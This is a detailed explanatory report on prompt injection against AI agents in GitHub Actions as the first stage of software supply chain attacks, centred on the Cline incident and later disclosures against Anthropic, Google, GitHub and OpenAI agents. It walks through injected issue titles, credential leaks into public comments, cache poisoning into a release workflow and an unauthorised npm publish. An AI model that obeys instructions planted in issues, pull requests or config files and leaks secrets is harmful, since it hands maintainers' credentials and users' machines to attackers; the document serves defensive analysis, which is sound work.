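# Prompt injection as the first stage of software supply chain attacks

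## How software is released automatically, and where AI agents enter

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker alters a package, an editor extension or an update somewhere between the developer's source code and the user's machine, and the normal update process delivers it to users who already trust the software. Such attacks are older than AI agents, but many software projects now let an AI agent (a language model that can use tools, such as running commands or editing files) read the bug reports and proposed changes that strangers send in. The agent often works inside the same automation that builds and publishes the software. An outsider can therefore attempt prompt injection, which means submitting text that the agent treats as instructions instead of as material to work on. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and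 colleagues, 2026) cites the attack on the coding tool Cline, where a prompt injection in an issue made it possible to publish an unauthorised package.

People disagree about how to assess this risk. An agent-only threat model covers only what an outsider can make the agent do with its own permissions, so if the agent can only label bug reports, the worst case is roughly a wrong label. A whole-path threat model traces access from the first untrusted input to the published release, and its worst case for the same agent can be much more serious because of the automated systems around the agent. Those systems are easiest to understand from a release in which nothing goes wrong.

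### From a code change to a user's machine

For example, a small JavaScript library might keep its source code on GitHub, a code-hosting service. A maintainer merges a bug fix into the default branch, the main line of the code, which only people with write access to the repository can do. The merge is an event, and events start the project's CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automation that tests, builds and publishes software. GitHub's version is GitHub Actions.

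The project defines this automation in workflows, which are sets of automated steps, defined in a repository, that start on an event such as a new issue or a push of new code. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes a workflow as a set of jobs, each made up of steps and run on a temporary machine called a runner. A step either runs a command or calls an "action", a reusable component that often lives in somebody else's repository. GitHub supplies fresh virtual machines as runners, but a project can also connect its own machines.

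Every job on a runner starts with a token that works for only one repository and expires when the job ends, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. The token can give as much access as a person with write rights has, which may include changing the project's releases. Maintainers can also store secrets, such as passwords and keys for outside services, with GitHub and pass them to the jobs that need them. Anyone who can run commands on the runner can collect the token and any secrets the job uses. GitHub blanks out secrets that appear in logs but concedes that "this is not a true security boundary".

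In the example, the job fetches the source code, downloads the packages that the library depends on, runs the tests and packs the result. To save time, the project keeps a build cache of files, such as downloaded dependencies, that one workflow run saves and later runs reuse. With release signing, the workflow then attaches a cryptographic signature to the finished package that shows which key or identity approved the release. Some projects add a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and which workflow produced the package.

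The release job then uploads the package to a registry, the public catalogue from which users install it (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). In the older arrangement, the job uses a publication token, a credential that lets anyone who holds it upload a new version of a package or extension. Maintainers store the token as a secret, but a thief who obtains it can publish from elsewhere. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived proof of the workflow's identity. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, a post from July 2026, GitHub ranks removing long-lived credentials from CI/CD above every other measure a project can take. A scan of Python projects from May 2026, *github actions security in python packages* (2026), flagged 44,181 repositories for not using trusted publishing. Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which holds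 each upload from a project that opts in until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor.

Distribution needs hardly any human decision. Tools such as Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, detect the new version and propose it to every project that depends on the library. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is three days old, except for security updates, because attackers count on a malicious version spreading before anyone notices it. For years, npm packages could also run their own scripts during installation, but npm 12 disables most of these scripts by default. With or without install scripts, the library's code ends up running on other people's machines with those people's permissions.

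### What strangers may start

In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, write a comment or propose a change through a pull request. The pull request usually comes from a fork, which is the contributor's own copy of the repository. Maintainers want the tests to run on the change before they read it, which means running a stranger's code on a runner.

GitHub deals with this by giving jobs for ordinary pull requests from forks a read-only token and no secrets, which leaves almost nothing on the runner worth stealing. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the restriction exists because the workflow file itself comes from the proposed change, so whoever opened the pull request controls the job's instructions as well as the code.

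Some chores need more rights, such as labelling a stranger's pull request, which requires write access to the repository. For these, GitHub offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which takes the workflow file from the default branch and grants a read/write token and access to secrets. This is safe as long as the workflow never runs the stranger's code, but maintainers regularly break that condition. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026), who handle security for the Python Software Foundation, do not blame carelessness, because "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one". Workflows triggered by a new issue or comment can have the same rights.

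| Event | Who can cause it | What the job can hold | Can it write to the default branch's cache? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push or merge to the default branch | People with write access | Usually a read/write token, plus secrets | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork, ordinary trigger | Anyone | Read-only token, no secrets | No, only to a separate cache |
| Pull request from a fork, `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Read/write token, plus secrets | By default, only before 26 June 2026 |
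| New issue or comment | Anyone | The repository's token, plus secrets | By default, only before 26 June 2026 |

GitHub tightened these defaults during 2026. *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout* (GitHub, 2026) announced that the standard action for fetching source code would refuse the most common ways of pulling a stranger's code into a privileged job. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set a date from which public repositories would have to allow the `pull_request_target` trigger explicitly. Neither change does much to secure workflows that start when someone posts an issue or comment. GitHub acknowledges that the first doesn't cover comment triggers, and the second applies only to `pull_request_target`. An agent that sorts incoming issues starts on these events and can read their text without fetching any code.

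### Shared parts between weak and strong workflows

In principle, strangers should be able to influence only workflows with few permissions, and publishing should happen in workflows they cannot start. But the two kinds of workflow share components, and the build cache is the most important one here.

According to GitHub's *dependency caching*, a run looks for saved files in its own branch first and then in the default branch, so runs in every branch can use the default branch's cache. Until 26 June 2026, GitHub let workflows write to the cache whatever event had started them, including events that any stranger can cause. Someone who got code running in a minor comment workflow could use it for cache poisoning, which means placing altered files in a build cache so that a later, more privileged run uses them. The release workflow would restore those files the next time it ran and execute them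 with access to its own secrets, so the minor workflow didn't need a publication token. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes this attack and a change that blocks it by default. Runs started by outsiders in the default branch's scope now get read-only access to the cache, though a maintainer can opt out and restore write access.

Cache poisoning was a practical problem before anyone connected an agent. Fiedler and Larson count the Python package Ultralytics among the victims. In December 2024, a poisoned cache led to malicious releases of it on PyPI. The May 2026 scan of Python projects, a month before the default changed, flagged 15,371 repositories for cache-poisoning patterns. That figure is an upper bound on how many were vulnerable, because the scan covers workflow files but not repository settings that might block an attack.

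Reusable actions are another shared part of build automation, and the best-known attack on build automation before agents came through one of them. In March 2025 somebody tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action. Fares and colleagues put the damage at tens of thousands of dependent workflows, and Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* gives a figure of over 23,000. The affected projects had changed nothing in their own repositories. Most projects refer to an action by a tag, a readable label such as a version number, and GitHub lets the action's owner move a tag to different code, as Schütze (2026) points out in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*. Workflows that identified the exact version by its cryptographic hash were safe. GitHub (2026) has since added lockfiles, which record the exact version of every action a workflow uses and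 became generally available in October 2026. The tj-actions attack involved no language model, so attackers already knew how to exploit this automation before agents added a new way into it.

### Agents in the build system

An agentic workflow is one in which an AI agent does at least one step. Agents commonly triage issues (reading and labelling each new one, and perhaps replying) and review pull requests. Others investigate failed tests or update documentation. Wang and colleagues describe how the workflow assembles the agent's task at run time by combining the maintainer's written instructions with material such as the issue text, comments, logs and repository files. The agent then acts inside the workflow's environment and may inherit its files, token and credentials for outside services.

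*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub code search from September 2026 that returned about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 mentioning Google's Gemini CLI action. The counts show that these actions are widely used, but they do not measure how many projects are open to attack. A repository with several such workflows is counted several times, and the search does not separate agents that any stranger can start from agents that only maintainers can call.

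Use will probably grow, since GitHub now offers the arrangement as a product. GitHub Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October 2026, on free and paid plans. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that maintainers describe the task in plain English and the tool turns the description into an ordinary workflow. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with narrow permissions do any writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover write permissions that a maintainer grants directly, or custom jobs.

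Prompt injection works on such agents because a language model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's issue as one sequence of tokens, and has no reliable way to rank an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term and named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Conventional workflows have a related weakness, since a comment pasted directly into a command can become part of the command. The workflow's author can prevent this by passing the comment strictly as data, but no equally clean fix exists for an agent, because its job is to interpret the stranger's words. Newer models follow planted instructions less often, and Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge this for text in the body of a pull request. They separate this from configuration-file injection,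 which is prompt injection through a project file that the agent loads as its owner's instructions. A pull request can include such a file.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the usual test for whether an injection can lead to theft. An agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then instruct the agent to find a secret and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. Isbarov and colleagues apply the test to CI/CD, where all three are easy to meet because the job holds a token, anyone can write the issue, and a secret can be leaked in a public comment.

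The trifecta is a test for leaks only, but other things can go wrong on a runner. For example, an agent might have permission to run commands but no valuable secrets in reach, in a workflow that could write to the shared cache under the old defaults. Its runner could have passed altered files to the release workflow, even though the agent looks fairly safe by this test because it has little private data to lose.

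### Five stages of an attack

A compound attack path is a sequence of weaknesses in different components, each giving access to the next. GitHub divides supply chain attacks into initial compromise, credential theft and propagation, and argues that no single security measure can stop them. A finer division is more useful for attacks that may begin with an agent, because it separates what happens to the agent from what happens afterward.

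1. Entry. A stranger's text or file reaches a workflow that acts on it. In a conventional workflow this requires a mistake by the author, while an agent reads such text as a matter of routine.
2. Code execution. Commands of the attacker's choice run on a runner, with the token and secrets of that job.
3. Move to a privileged workflow. The attacker gets from that first runner into a workflow that strangers cannot start, for example through a poisoned cache.
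4. Publishing authority. The attacker obtains a publication token or a signing key, or gets altered files into a workflow whose identity the registry already accepts.
5. Distribution. The registry offers the altered version and users' machines install it.

Real attacks can skip stages. Tampering with tj-actions put hostile code directly on the runners of projects that used it, without an issue or pull request in any of them. If a maintainer gives the triage agent's own job a publication token, the attack no longer needs the third stage, and an analysis of the agent alone would reveal the danger. The danger is harder to detect when the agent's job has no such token. An agent-only threat model then ends at the second stage, but the outcome depends on caches, stored tokens and registry rules that do not appear in the list of the agent's permissions.

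## The Cline incident: from an issue-reading agent to an unauthorised package

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that runs as an extension in editors such as Visual Studio Code or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 17 February 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 of the CLI on npm without permission, and for about eight hours people who installed it also got a second program they had not asked for. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) how a stranger could obtain Cline's publication tokens by opening a single issue. The path to the tokens began with an AI agent that sorted incoming issues, even though the agent's own job held none of them.

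Cline has since confirmed the weaknesses that Khan described. This does not show that the intruder used them, and most of the evidence on that point comes from other people.

### An agent with few permissions and a command line

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude Code action whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to save them work by analysing the issue and writing a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The agent could run shell commands and read and edit files. The security company Aikido had already described this pattern in its PromptPwnd research, and Khan's finding builds on that research, according to The Hacker News (2026).

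The job's formal permissions let it read the repository and write to issues but not change code, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). Khan found only one secret directly exposed, the key the workflow used to call Anthropic's model. Under a threat model that covered only the agent, the worst case would probably have been misleading replies on the issue tracker and a stolen key that somebody could use to run up charges.

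Khan tested the first two stages of the path, entry and code execution, on a copy of Cline's repository with his own Anthropic key. The copy's workflow differed from the original only in a setting for more detailed logs. In every attempt the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instructions in the issue title and installed a package Khan had prepared. The package ran a script during installation, so the agent couldn't inspect the code first. The test shows that the injection worked on this configuration, but it gives no useful success rate because Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made.

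### Through the cache into the nightly release

Cline also had a workflow that built and published a test version of its software every night around 2 AM UTC. It ran on a schedule, so no outsider could start it, and it restored its dependencies from the build cache.

The triage workflow didn't use caching, but it ran on the default branch, like the nightly workflow, and could write to the same cache. An attacker who controlled the triage runner could therefore poison the cache to reach the nightly workflow and its secrets. This move to a privileged workflow is the third stage of the path, and it didn't need any of the permissions listed for the triage job.

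A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job did not have permission to delete one. Khan explains that a change GitHub made in November 2025 largely removed this protection. GitHub began clearing out surplus entries as soon as a repository exceeded its storage limit, rather than once a day, so an attacker could displace genuine entries within a single run of the triage workflow. GitHub's read-only default of June 2026 would have blocked this step, but it came four months after the incident.

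The nightly workflow held three publication tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, another catalogue of editor extensions. Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, and the production workflow restored nothing from the cache. But an attacker with the nightly tokens could bypass both precautions, because those tokens could also publish production versions.

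The nightly workflow's tokens could also publish production releases because of how the registries grant access. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline's nightly and production CLI were versions of the same package. Storing a separate token for each workflow would not have helped, since both would have granted the same access. The approval rule controlled who could run the production workflow, but someone with a stolen token could publish from elsewhere without running it. Khan recommended giving the nightly builds their own package and publisher. Without that separation, taking over the nightly workflow was enough to reach the fourth stage, publishing authority.

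### Unanswered reports and a surviving token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's advertised security address. A week later, after another researcher had tried to reach the team on Discord, he wrote to one of Cline's developers. On 18 January he sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on X. He sent a last email on 7 February and received a ticket number, then published his findings on 9 February.

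Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's post. It could have made such a quick fix in the first days of January, and it admitted to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

The delay mattered because somebody else had found the same vulnerability. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's real repository, with a prompt injection in its title. The issue dated from 28 January, almost four weeks after Khan's first report and twelve days before his post, so the intruder cannot have learned the method from the post. According to Bargury, the title came from Khan's test repository, where similar issues had been publicly visible since 2 January. Khan confirmed that this repository had been public until shortly before Bargury asked. His testing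 therefore seems to have revealed the method, although only Cline could fix the vulnerability.

On 9 February Cline also began to rotate its credentials, cancelling the old ones and issuing replacements. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX that still worked, and he forwarded the information. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all three publication tokens and that every earlier token was now invalid. It said it had also checked every release published between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. It concluded that users did not need to do anything.

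Cline was wrong about the npm token because someone had deleted a different one by mistake and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked the rotation on the page where npm lists an organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the kind of token that had been exposed. Trying to log in with the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

It is not clear whether Cline tried again to rotate its credentials after the anonymous warning. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists a second rotation on 11 February, but Cline mentioned only the error of 9 February in its later correction to Khan. Either way, the exposed npm token still worked a week after the warning. Snyk also writes that the intruder exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's post. This is misleading because the triage workflow no longer existed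 by then, and whoever held the token did not need to manipulate an agent again.

### Eight hours on npm

In the fifth stage, distribution, someone used the token to publish cline@2.3.0 at 3:26 AM Pacific time on 17 February. According to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in the OSV vulnerability database entry *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the CLI program was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous version, 2.2.3, and only the package's description file differed. The intruder had added an installation script to that file that fetched OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent unrelated to Cline.

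*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline did not publish a clean version, 2.4.0, until 11:23 AM. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, and this time it revoked the right token.

StepSecurity was suspicious partly because an ordinary user account had published the package to npm without a provenance attestation, whereas earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found the same change in npm's records and concluded that Cline had set up trusted publishing without disabling token-based publishing.

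The accounts are not fully consistent about how Cline published its releases before the attack. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, but Khan had found an npm token in the nightly workflow, and Cline's letter of 11 February attributed the npm versions to authorised accounts. The advisory describes trusted publishing as the arrangement that applies "now". Cline may have been partway through switching to it when the attack came. In any case, npm still accepted a long-lived token on 17 February, so trusted publishing did not stop someone from publishing with the token.

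StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The figure is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the thirty days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. But automated builds also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so the count doesn't support the headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), which is some independent evidence that the script ran on real machines.

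OpenClaw is not malware, but it can run commands and read files, which makes it a powerful program to install without the user's consent. In normal use, a background service keeps it running. Likhith treats this service as a lasting foothold for an attacker, but Plate found that version 2.3.0 neither installed nor started the service, and thought the attack resembled a prank. Plate's account is the better guide to the harm because it concerns what this release did, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running.

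The known harm is an unwanted but non-malicious program on an unknown number of machines. Cline's extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains editors were unaffected. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

People still disagree about how serious the incident was. The advisory rates its severity as low, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same version as malicious code. Bargury rejects the low rating outright. Much of the disagreement is about whether to rate what the intruder did or what the intruder could have done. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, distinguishes between the two. It argues that a more capable attacker could have put a backdoor into the VS Code extension, which had more than five million installations, many of them set to update automatically.

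Publishing a compromised extension would have required a token for one of the extension catalogues. The nightly workflow held tokens for both, and Cline says it successfully replaced them on 9 February. If so, the token that remained valid could be used to publish the CLI but not the extensions. The anonymous email of 10 February claimed that an OpenVSX credential was also still valid, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

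### What Cline changed

On the day of Khan's post, Cline removed the workflows in which bots handled issues and pull requests, and stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache. After the unauthorised release, it moved npm publishing to trusted publishing with provenance attestations. According to grith's summary, Cline's post-mortem also lists outside audits, checks on credential rotation and a disclosure process with deadlines.

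Removing the cache from the publishing workflows may be the most important of these changes, because it would have blocked this attack path even if the triage agent had stayed. Trusted publishing gives less complete protection. The nightly version that Plate examined was published this way, under the same npm package as the production releases, so someone who took over the nightly workflow could presumably still publish under Cline's name while it ran. Cline told Khan that any future triage bot would have stricter limits on its privileges and access to secrets. In its letters to him, Cline did not mention publishing nightly builds under a separate identity, as he had recommended.

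### How the intruder got the token

The public record is strong at both ends of the path and weaker in the middle.

| Stage | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An archived issue with an injected title, opened on Cline's repository on 28 January | The author copied the title from Khan's tests |
| Code execution | Khan's successful tests in a copy of the repository | The agent also ran the intruder's code on Cline's own runner |
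| Move to a privileged workflow | Unusual failures in the nightly workflow from 31 January to 3 February | A poisoned cache caused them, and the poisoning began in the triage workflow |
| Publishing authority | Somebody published with a valid npm token on 17 February | The token came from the nightly workflow |
| Distribution | The advisory, npm's records and StepSecurity's download count | Most downloads led to an installation |

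When Khan published on 9 February, he already suspected that someone had poisoned Cline's cache. Several nightly runs had failed without output in the clean-up step of the standard action that fetches source code, and the workflow that published to npm had failed in the same way. Khan writes that genuine failures of this kind are extremely rare. He recognised the pattern because a demonstration tool he had released leaves the same trace when it malfunctions. But he could not tell how the intruder had got in, and called the triage workflow only "the most obvious path".

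Bargury identified the missing first step. On 28 January, an account with a name very close to that of GitHub's own automation forked Cline's repository, and twelve minutes later it opened the issue with the injected title. After about five minutes, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". More test issues followed until 31 January, the day the strange failures began. The injected title directed the agent to code in the account's fork. That code fetched a further file, which Bargury could not recover. The archive preserves what people posted on GitHub, so it shows the attempt but not what the agent did in response.

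An earlier post on the same investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the entry point "confirmed". That is fair if it means that somebody attempted the injection on Cline's real repository. Bargury's full report also attributes the theft and the publication to this one account with high confidence, but the evidence for that attribution is thinner. Bargury investigated with an AI tool called Raptor, and some of the first attributions were wrong. Khan had to explain that two of the suspected accounts were his own, and mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of the work, records a correction that separated Khan's test server from the intruder's. A draft in that log still left open whether the account's owner had published version 2.3.0 or a third party had the stolen tokens by then.

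Khan has become more certain. In an update quoted in The Register's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he says that he never tested on Cline's own repository, and that someone else found his test, used it against Cline and obtained the credentials. He is well placed to judge because he had watched Cline's workflow runs since January and received the anonymous email, but his statement doesn't include a record of the theft.

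Cline has not fully established how the token was stolen either. In its post-mortem, it accepts that the triage workflow was vulnerable and that a third party used the exposed token, but it describes the steps in between as things an attacker "could" do. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The AI Incident Database says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the injection. Plate's article, last updated in October 2026, says only that the attacker "supposedly" got hold of a long-lived token. None of these accounts includes a log of the agent running the attacker's code or of the token leaving a runner.

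Khan's path through the agent and the cache is by far the most likely explanation for how the token leaked, but it is still an inference. The order of events fits it well: the injected issue came first, followed by the failures in the nightly workflow, the email about working credentials and the release. The token could have leaked in some other way, for example from a maintainer's computer, but no public evidence points to that.

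The intruder's motive is harder to judge. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, because the payload was harmless and the intruder had just used the same account to test a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. But a harmless demonstration would not normally install software on strangers' machines, and the release came a week after Cline had learned that someone else might have its credentials. In the New Relic attempts, which did not involve a language model, the intruder tried to inject a command into a workflow through a branch name, an old and well-understood technique. A day later, the intruder tried the issue title on Cline's agent.

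## Disclosures that ended with stolen credentials

The general technique had been public for weeks when somebody tried an injected issue title on Cline's agent in January 2026. In *PromptPwnd*, a report published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, Daelman showed how text in an issue could make an AI agent reveal the credentials of the workflow it was running in. Other researchers then did the same to agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Most of them stopped once they had a credential and reported the flaw to the vendor, so their work does not show how much further an attacker could have gone.

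### Google's issue-sorting agent

Daelman's main target was the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Google used the agent to sort incoming issues there, and the workflow copied each issue's title and body into the agent's instructions. The agent had access to a key for Google's Gemini model, a Google Cloud access token and the repository's own token, which could read and change issues and pull requests. Aikido ran Daelman's test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it never held a working Google secret. In the test, an issue with planted instructions led the agent to write the model key and the repository token into the issue's text. On a public repository, any visitor would have been able to read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

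Aikido advertised the result as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise CI/CD. Lower on the same page, Daelman calls it only "one of the first verified instances", which better fits a test on a private copy.

Aikido also said the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders can't check this, because Aikido did not name the companies and, according to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, withheld some of its evidence while they worked on fixes. Daelman writes that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that only collaborators could start some of these. Aikido does not report taking a credential from any of these companies.

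A project's exposure also depends on its settings. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action do not run for people without write access. A maintainer must turn this protection off before a stranger can start the agent, and with Codex a second protective setting would also have to be off. Where a maintainer had opened the Claude Code action to everyone, Daelman found it "almost always possible" to leak a repository token with high permissions. This held even if the workflow did not copy the stranger's text into the agent's instructions, because the agent could look up the text with its own tools.

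In April 2026, after Google's quick fix in December, researchers at Pillar Security found another vulnerable agent sorting issues on google/draco, one of Google's live public repositories. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that the text of a single issue made the agent publish a Gemini model key and identity credentials. The researchers blanked the issue immediately and told Google on 16 April. Google deleted the exposed issues that day and disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day.

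Pillar found the same workflow in at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI's. It traced the design to example templates and a best-practices page that Google had published for users of its action, so projects that followed Google's advice may have copied the weakness.

Maintainers could list the few commands an agent was allowed to run, but a flaw in Gemini CLI itself made it ignore the details of that list when it ran in a mode that approves every action automatically. Google's advisory of 24 April, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), announced a version that enforces the list.

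### "Comment and Control"

On 15 April 2026, the day before Pillar's report to Google, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three vendors' agents under the name "Comment and Control". Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University had helped extend the work from Anthropic's agent to the others. In each attack, the attacker submitted text and received the stolen credential through GitHub, and so needed no server.

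Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, and the agent published an Anthropic model key and the repository's token as if they were a review finding. With Google's Gemini CLI action, an issue title and several comments made the agent post the full model key in public. GitHub's Copilot agent leaked four credentials, including a repository token, after reading issue text that GitHub's normal view hides. Guan had to bypass three extra protections that GitHub had built around Copilot. The attack also required someone on the victim's side to assign the issue to Copilot, which doesn't start work otherwise.

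All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities). The amounts had little to do with the stated severity. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100, while Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but reopened it after Guan showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then paid $500.

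The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked one command and expanded its documentation, but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but did not change its tools. GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

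None of the three vendors published an advisory or requested an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* (Microsoft owns GitHub). Projects pinned to an older version of one of these actions therefore got no standard warning to update.

The pull request attack works on fewer projects than the demonstration suggests. In his post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan acknowledges that an outsider's pull request title could expose the Anthropic key only if the project had given pull requests from forks access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`. The attack on Google's agent didn't need this setting, because that agent read issues and comments.

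### A model key in Microsoft's laboratory

In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in the Claude Code action, which Cline had used to sort issues. Microsoft's researchers built a test workflow that anyone could start. Opening the action to strangers automatically turns on a protection that keeps secrets away from the agent's shell commands, but the protection did not cover all of the agent's tools. Using text that an outsider could plant in an issue or comment, the researchers extracted the Anthropic model key, even though the model tends to refuse such requests and GitHub filters leaked secrets. A different flaw in the same action could have let an outsider take over a repository.

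Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The flaw took some skill to find. An AI model searching for weaknesses from the outside found nothing in an hour. The researchers found the flaw only after they gave the model the action's code and directed its work themselves.

Microsoft had started looking because it saw strangers attempting prompt injection against several vendors' agents in public repositories. One target was a fork of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent answered new issues and could propose changes. An issue disguised as a feature request got the agent to open a pull request that added hidden code to a documentation page. If someone had merged the pull request, the code would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the issue's author was using the fork to find out which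 injections worked.

This attempt did not involve a stolen credential. The agent's ordinary permission to propose changes was enough, and the remaining safeguard was the decision to merge. A threat model that covers only the agent should include such a case, since proposing changes is one of the agent's permitted actions.

### The CVEs behind the August headlines

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes them as compromising the vendors' own repositories, in their default configurations, through a single untrusted issue. The findings about Anthropic and Google trace to two CVE entries from June, CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-12537. Both entries are narrower than the headlines, and only one concerns prompt injection.

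CVE-2026-54316 is a data exfiltration flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic had pre-approved an entire website, including pages that outsiders could publish there, so the agent could contact those pages without asking for permission. The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that an attacker who had already injected instructions could use these requests to extract data. The attacker would therefore have needed another way to inject the instructions.

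Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 on an older version of the standard scale and 6.0 on the current one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, uses the lower rating of medium. Underhill reports that Novee also ran code through an injected issue and took GitHub and Anthropic credentials, and that Anthropic issued several patches along the way. The CVE entry doesn't document those earlier steps, but it shows that the flaw lasted until version 2.1.163, so a project that had updated in May because of Microsoft's finding was still exposed to this one.

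CVE-2026-12537 arose because Gemini CLI, when run in CI/CD, trusted whatever folder it started in, and a stranger's pull request could put a configuration file there. According to Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a malicious file let an outsider run commands on the runner before the agent's sandbox had started. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, notes that the attack involved no prompt injection or model decision. It also wasn't configuration-file injection, because the agent did not have to read the file as instructions.

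The two Gemini flaws are easy to confuse because Google fixed them together in April and covered both in one advisory, with a single severity score of 10. The advisory credits Meged and Lisichkin. Lisichkin's flaw, the ignored list of commands, is the one that an attacker reached through prompt injection. It had no CVE number when SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* covered it. CVE-2026-12537, the entry Google published in June, describes only the trusted folder flaw, which is an ordinary software flaw in a product that contains an agent rather than a case of prompt injection.

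The OpenAI finding instead involved AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for its instructions. In a workflow that ran the agent several times, an early run could change that file, so instructions an attacker planted in the first run could control later runs. OpenAI separated the workflow stages in its own repository and now warns users to treat the file as untrusted.

### What a thief could do next

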